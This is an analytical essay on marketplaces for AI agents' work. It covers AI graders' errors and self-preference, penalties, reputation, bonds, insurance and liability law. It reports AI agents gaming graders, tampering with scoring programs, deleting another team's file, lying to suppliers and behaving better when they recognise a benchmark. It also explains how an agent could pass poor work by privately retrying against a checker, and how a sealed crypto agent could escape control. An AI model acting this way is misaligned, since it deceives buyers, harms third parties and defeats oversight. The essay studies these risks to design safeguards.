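*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge work that has no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs, while an estimated 77% of other researchers' judgments would have agreed. Most models did little better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are very capable at other tasks.

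Suppose a checker made errors at these rates when deciding whether to accept work. If it was wrong 40% of the time about both good and poor work, even checking every submission would not make honest work the more profitable choice on the $10 job, because the required audit rate would be 0.35 / (1 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 1.75, or 175% of jobs. A checker that was wrong 23% of the time would need to check 65% of jobs. A $25 penalty would lower the required q to 0.10 and the weaker checker's audit rate to 50%. These figures are only an illustration, because comparing two proposals is a different task from accepting or rejecting one.

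With 92 pairs, the models' scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. They think future models could close the gap with people.

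People are imperfect judges too. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%, and also requiring a two-point difference raised it to 77%. A buyer who replaces an AI checker with one hurried expert may gain very little.

Models tend to favour their own work when they judge it. Hong's November 2026 test for Epoch AI, which used Epoch's own research tasks, found that models preferred their output to better work by people. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and were sometimes more biased. A seller that used the same model as the buyer's checker could therefore have an advantage over one that did better work with a different model or by hand.

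Some evidence conflicts with this. *The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment in which coding agents rated code labelled with an author. Claude rated code labelled as its own about the same as code labelled as OpenAI Codex's, and both agents rated code labelled as human somewhat higher. This may be compatible with the earlier evidence if models favour a familiar style largely regardless of the name on the work. In that case, removing the author's name would not correct the bias.

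A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of poor work. If their errors are independent, only 4% gets past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 10% gets past both, and if they make the same mistakes, 20% still does. Catalini and colleagues warn that checking AI with AI creates false confidence for this reason. How much the errors overlap depends on which models the buyer combines, and the buyer can measure the overlap by giving both checkers work with known faults.

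### Sellers that practise on the checker

The audit rates in the table assume that the seller can't tell which poor work will pass. An agent that can use the same checker in private can keep making attempts until one passes. Suppose each poor attempt costs $0.50 to produce and $0.05 to check, and has a 30% chance of passing. The agent needs 3.3 attempts on average, which cost about $1.83 in total. It submits only the version that passed, so the checker never rejects its submissions, even though it rejects 70% of poor work that hasn't been screened this way. The agent makes $8.17, compared with $6 for good work.

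The checker can still deter the agent if finding a poor version that passes costs more than doing good work. This search costs $0.55 / m on average, which exceeds the $4 cost of good work when m is below 13.75%. Above that rate, the buyer needs to keep the checker secret, change it often, or limit the number of submissions. If poor attempts get cheaper, the checker has to be more accurate. At one cent per attempt and one cent per check, m would have to be below 0.5%.

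Developers can cause the same problem without meaning to if they train a model on an AI grader's scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but Epoch AI's results fit it. Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmarks, but when people graded their work on Epoch's own tasks, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. Astra might also be worse at this kind of work for reasons unrelated to graders.

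A buyer can protect itself by having a person review a random sample of the work that the AI checker accepted. Reviewing 20 of every 1,000 accepted jobs at $2 each would cost four cents per accepted job and show roughly how much of the accepted work was poor. But to deter a seller that had learned to beat the checker, the person would have to review 35% of jobs in the $10 example, or 10% if the seller stood to lose another $25.

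### Moving on to the next unchecked quality

Sellers under scrutiny tend to improve what the buyer can see. In Schneider's field experiment on garages, reviewed by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, an undercover customer said on some visits that he was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, and on others that he was about to leave. Mechanics who could expect him to return charged about 37% less for the diagnosis, but they did as much unnecessary work and missed as many faults.

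AI-generated designs may show a similar pattern. Pipeline Mag's *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-generated, reports on a test in which all 15 models met more than 90% of the criteria in each design brief. The best model beat the human reference, but the models' designs looked more like one another than like people's designs. A buyer who wanted a distinctive website would have had to judge distinctiveness separately. The models may produce similar designs because they learned from similar material, so the similarity is not evidence that they neglected originality in order to pass.

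Whether such shifts leave the buyer worse off depends on what sellers were providing before. Suppose a buyer values accuracy in a research summary at up to $9 and good judgment about what to include at up to $6. If sellers were providing neither, a check that guarantees accuracy raises the summary's value from nothing to $9, even if sellers still show no judgment. But if sellers were already providing 60% of each, the summary was worth $9 before the check. If they respond by making it fully accurate and giving up on judgment, it is still worth $9, but the buyer has also paid for the check.

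Agents that care only about profit are more like the sellers in the first case, since they have no reason to provide quality that isn't measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding only what can be measured therefore applies less to them than to conscientious people or models trained to be conscientious. Buyers of these agents' work can usually add checks with less risk of losing quality they were getting for free.

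Checking only some qualities can also make honest work more profitable than poor work. Each additional check forces the agent to do another part of the job properly, which raises C, the cost of poor work that passes. If C rises from $0.50 to $3, the required detection probability for the $10 job falls from 0.35 to 0.10. Once C reaches H, the agent saves nothing by doing poor work. Checking qualities that cost little to get right, such as spelling, raises C only slightly, but requiring the agent to reproduce its calculations could raise it a lot.

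Buyers also have to use the information a check gives them. In the GPT-5.1 markets, verifiability had mixed effects partly because buyers gave little attention to sellers' margins. An agent can leave for a market with weaker checks, as Edelman expected cheats to do. The total amount of poor work then falls only if buyers there pay less for it or introduce checks of their own.

None of these measures protects people outside the transaction, such as those who receive the spam that a client has ordered.

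## Making agents and their owners answerable

A penalty deters poor work only if the agent has something to lose. In the $10 job, where good work costs $4 and poor work $0.50, a further loss L of $25 greatly reduces the checking a buyer must do. But an agent with $8 in its wallet cannot lose $25. If it can also open a new account for free, a bad record does it little harm, and its real L is close to zero whatever penalty it agreed to.

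### Reputation as future income

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what could keep sellers honest if no court enforced their promises. Buyers can stop dealing with a seller who cheats, but this hurts only a seller who was making a profit on honest sales. The expected future profit must therefore exceed the gain from cheating once. If g is the chance that each job leads to another, an honest agent can expect g / (1 − g) more jobs, and the condition is:

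g / (1 − g) × (P − H) ≥ H − C

With a 90% chance of another job after each one, the agent expects nine more, so keeping its customers is worth more than saving $3.50 now only if the price is at least $4.39. At $4.10, it would do better to take the saving and lose them. With only a 50% chance of another job, the price must be at least $7.50. A very low price is therefore a warning sign, and buyers who always choose the cheapest seller, as GPT-5.1 tended to, weaken the incentive that reputation provides. That incentive is also weak for an agent about to run out of money, because it has little future income to protect.

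These figures hold only if customers learn about every poor job before they buy again. If customers discover only a fifth of poor jobs, the minimum price rises from $4.39 to $5.94. If they discover only one in 50, as might happen with a security audit, it rises to $23.44. A buyer who values the work at $15 won't pay that, so reputation alone cannot keep the seller honest.

Cheap new identities weaken reputation further. If a new account costs $1 and immediately attracts customers at the old price, a cheat loses only $1 and saves $3.50. Friedman and Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely. To deter cheating here, starting again would have to cost at least $3.50. Buyers could impose that cost by paying a newcomer only $3.30 for each of its first five good jobs, a loss of 70 cents per job,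 before paying the normal price. Honest newcomers would bear the same loss, and one with only $3 could not afford the $4 needed to do the first job.

### Identities that last

According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives agents an identity and a reputation that they can take from one marketplace to another. The standard does not stop a dishonest agent from abandoning a bad record and registering again. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a June survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), lists the ability to open accounts without identification among cryptocurrency's characteristic features. To make identities scarce, someone has to tie each one to a person or company.

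Some marketplaces already have to identify their sellers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, all but the smallest marketplaces must collect a trader's name, address, identity document and payment details before the trader can sell goods or services to consumers. The US INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify sellers who make at least 200 sales totaling at least $5,000 in a year, but it covers only new physical goods. The US law would not cover an agent selling code audits, and the EU law would not cover it if its customers were businesses.

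The marketplace pays for these checks, passes the cost on to sellers, and usually makes the first decision about whether to ban someone. The checks shut out honest people who lack documents or need to stay anonymous, as well as any agent without an owner.

An owner can also keep the same name and replace the model behind it, so that a careless model keeps the ratings a careful one earned. Allen and colleagues describe a technology that could expose the switch, called a trusted execution environment. It is an isolated part of a computer chip that can certify which program produced an output. A buyer could use such a certificate to confirm that a seller still runs the same model with the same instructions, but not that the work is good. The certificate could also help enforce the disclosure of objectives, which Erlei's experiment guaranteed by design.

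### Bonds and insurance

A performance bond works even if the agent has no reputation, because the agent deposits the money before it starts. The size of the bond depends on how often the buyer catches poor work. If the buyer also withholds the price, the $10 job requires these amounts:

| Poor work caught | Minimum bond |
|---|---|
| 35% | None |
| 20% | $7.50 |
| 10% | $25 |
| 5% | $60 |
| 1% | $340 |

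Each job needs its own bond. If one $60 bond covered 20 jobs, an agent that did them all badly would save $70. At a 5% detection rate, it would expect to lose only about $48, including the payments buyers withheld.

Someone also has to decide when the agent forfeits its bond, and software can do this for some work. Allen and colleagues describe Oraichain, a blockchain service where each request comes with test cases and the supplier must pass a minimum number to get paid. Nobody can write such tests for a legal memo, and a human arbitrator who charged $50 would cost more than a $10 job. If the client receives the forfeited bond, a $60 bond on that job also gives the client a reason to complain about good work. Giving the bond to a third party removes that incentive, but the client then gains less by reporting poor work.

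An arbitrator's mistakes make bonds more expensive. If the arbitrator wrongly rejects 1% of good jobs and catches 5% of poor ones, the bond must rise from $60 to $77.50. An honest agent would then lose about 88 cents a job on average in forfeited bonds and unpaid work.

Requiring a bond excludes honest, skilled agents that have no savings, while a well-funded fraudster can easily post one. A backer could put up the money for a promising agent in return for a fee. The backer would then have good reason to check the agent's work before the client saw it.

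Insurance requires less cash in advance. Suppose poor work leads to a $100 claim on 5% of jobs and good work on 0.5%. The insurer then pays an average of $5 per job for a careless agent and 50 cents for a careful one. If the insurer can tell them apart and charges accordingly, poor work adds $4.50 to the premium and saves only $3.50, so the agent earns more by being careful. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the victim still gets compensation but the agent has no reason to improve. The insurer could fix this by inspecting the work, raising premiums after claims, or making the agent pay the first part of each claim.

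Customers pay for some of this through higher prices. The insurer makes the first decision on a claim and saves money by refusing it, so victims need a court or regulator to hear appeals. New agents may struggle to get cover because they have no claims history, and changing an established agent's model makes its history less informative.

### Making someone else pay

If an agent can't pay for the harm it causes, the law can make its owner pay. The owner chooses the agent's instructions and keeps the profit, so it usually makes sense to hold the owner responsible. In the student experiments, liability worked better than any other rule, but the experimenters enforced it perfectly and at no cost.

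An owner can avoid much of the penalty by putting the agent in a company with few assets. In the earlier example of insecure code, ordinary code saved the seller $4, so with a 5% chance of being held responsible, damages had to be $80 to offset the saving. A company that owns only $50 can expect to lose at most $2.50, which is less than it saves. Shavell (1986) called this *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital would reduce the problem, but would also keep out honest owners who can't afford either.

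The model's developer usually has more money and can change how every copy behaves, but it may not know what a particular owner told the agent to do. It would recover its liability costs by charging all its customers more, including the careful ones, and small developers might leave the market. A platform can see many of an agent's transactions and can sometimes hold its earnings, so it is well placed to stop repeated fraud. But if it were liable for every bad job, it would have reason to turn away unfamiliar sellers.

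Courts would settle disputes over these liabilities, but hardly anyone will sue over $10. Recovering small losses requires a regulator, a group lawsuit or a marketplace that can issue refunds.

### American and European law in 2026

Neither American nor EU law treats an AI agent as a legal person that can answer for its own conduct. In the US, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. According to the act's official commentary, the software is a tool and its user is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises these contracts, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. In the EU, contract law is mostly national. The Electronic Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic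 contracts, but leaves them to decide who is bound when an agent exceeds its instructions.

An owner can break rules on deception without planning to lie. The US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the commission does not have to prove intent. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities don't have to prove intent or negligence to act against a trader that misleads consumers. This matters for agents like El and Zou's, which became slightly less truthful despite instructions to be honest. The EU directive protects only consumers, so a wholesaler deceived by an invented rival bid would have to rely on other laws.

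Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. If a cartel overcharges customers by $100, damages of $300 remove its expected profit when customers win at least a third of the time. It is less clear whether an owner has made an agreement if its agent fixes prices with another agent without the owner's knowledge. EU law forbids both agreements and looser "concerted practices". The European Commission's 2023 guidelines compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control and hold the firm liable for what it does. EU fines can reach 10% of a firm's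 annual turnover, which is only €600 for a business that takes in €6,000 a year.

Emails like those in the vending simulation would be strong evidence of a cartel. If the agents learned to follow one another's prices without communicating, customers could pay just as much but have a much weaker legal case.

The law also makes developers answerable for some harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not money spent on a worthless research summary. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 decision in which a US federal judge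 in Florida allowed a product liability case against a chatbot's developers to continue after a teenager's suicide, without finding the developers liable.

### Agents with no reachable owner

These laws are of little use if nobody can find the owner or control the agent. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". They consider it an open question which such threats are realistic and how to reduce them.

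*Agent Inheritance Protocol* explains how such an agent could work. It runs in a trusted execution environment, where it generates its own secret keys. Nobody else, including the person who launched it, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's memory or sign a payment for it. It buys access to language models from decentralised networks, and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that anyone can buy computing from such networks without an account or a company's consent. Any smart contracts it publishes stay on the blockchain. In 2016, stopping one rogue contract, The DAO, required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network.

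Spore.fun, the early experiment in which agents reproduce, already uses much of this technology. Its agents issued their own tokens to pay their running costs. Some lines died out, and others found ways to exploit the platforms they used.

Suing such an agent would be pointless because a court could neither imprison it nor make it hand over its keys. A performance bond would still work, since the agent gives up control of the money before it starts the job. Buyers who insisted on bonds would not need to know who, if anyone, owned the agent. But bonds protect only people who deal with the agent directly. An agent that sends spam or steals from a smart contract doesn't need its victims' agreement, so they have no chance to require a bond.

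Outsiders can also restrict what the agent does with its money. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, can freeze tokens at a particular address, though an agent could avoid this by holding a currency with no issuer. Ordinary payment companies have more control. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes services that let agents use existing card networks or bank accounts on behalf of consumers, so the company can still identify a customer. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated purchases of computing power and making fully automated participation more expensive, though honest agents would face the same costs.

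Investigators may also be able to trace the money to a person. Qu and colleagues describe three ways a developer could arrange the finances of an agent's copies. The copies could share the developer's wallet, pay the developer a share of their surplus like a tax, or keep everything they earn. Qu and colleagues expect the first two to appear earlier because the developer profits from them. Those are also the two that leave payments for investigators to follow.

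Another proposal is to give the agent a limited legal personality, so that a court could fine it and require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Qu and colleagues warn that people could use this status to escape responsibility for their agents. They would let authorities seize the agent's funds, but would also keep the people who enable or profit from it liable, especially those who left out required safeguards. For a sealed agent with its own wallet, seizure would still depend on a company such as Circle.

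Agents are often less independent than their marketing suggests, so for now there is usually a person or company to hold responsible. Coin Insider reports that the IC3 survey lists the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous as a common misconception, because a wallet neither makes the agent more intelligent nor lets it carry out its decisions independently. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes research covering more than 1,900 projects, in which most of the platforms that advertised AI agents showed no clear evidence that the agents traded on their own.

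### Honest models and profitable ones

A model that won't cheat needs less policing, and models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures cheating in 20 models. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

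The test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and doing something forbidden. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, but the uncertainty range ran from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to attribute to such uncertainty.

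Testing models could be much cheaper than checking their work. If a $100,000 test covers a model that does ten million jobs, it costs one cent per job, compared with $2 for an expert's check. Testing would also protect people outside the transaction, since a model that refuses to send spam will refuse even when the client would be satisfied with the result.

But the person who chooses the model may not want an honest one. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a game in which owners first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with one another. They warn that letting owners choose these preferences could lead to a "race to the bottom". Suppose two agents are dividing $10. Two fair agents take $5 each, while a ruthless agent gets $8 from a fair one and leaves it $2. Two ruthless agents often fail to reach a deal and average only $3 each. Each owner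 does better with a ruthless agent whatever the other chooses, so both choose one and together they get $6 instead of $10.

An owner whose buyers rarely catch poor work faces a similar temptation. A certificate could change this if buyers paid more for certified sellers, as Erlei's buyers moved to sellers with generous objectives once those objectives were visible. Buyers would also need proof that the certified model was doing the work. Where buyers or victims have no say, liability would have to make the dishonest model less profitable.

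A good score in one test may not carry over to other kinds of work. Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test but lied to suppliers and refused refunds in the vending simulation. Owners can also change a model's behaviour through its instructions, as happened in the GPT-5.1 markets. A low cheating rate does not make a model useful, since an agent that gave up on every task would have a rate of zero.

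Certifiers' judgements may be unreliable. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, has found that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations, so it built software to search its old test records for cheating. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual, as Fable 5.2 did when told that its task was part of a benchmark. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to developers. A certifier that depended on such customers would have reason to be lenient.

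A strict standard would exclude some honest users as well. The tracker's four models with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. A marketplace that set a limit of 10% would turn away agents built on any of the four, including those whose owners chose the model for its low price and carefully checked its work.

Testing each model alone can also miss cheating that agents pick up from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. The share that cheated was 94% when the teammate's work had been accepted, and still 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

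Vaid's agents were teammates with a shared record, but competing sellers often can't see each other's work. The risk is probably greatest when one owner runs many copies that learn from the same sales history. A certifier could test for this risk by giving the model a history that includes a few profitable frauds, and a marketplace could keep rejected work out of the records that other agents read.
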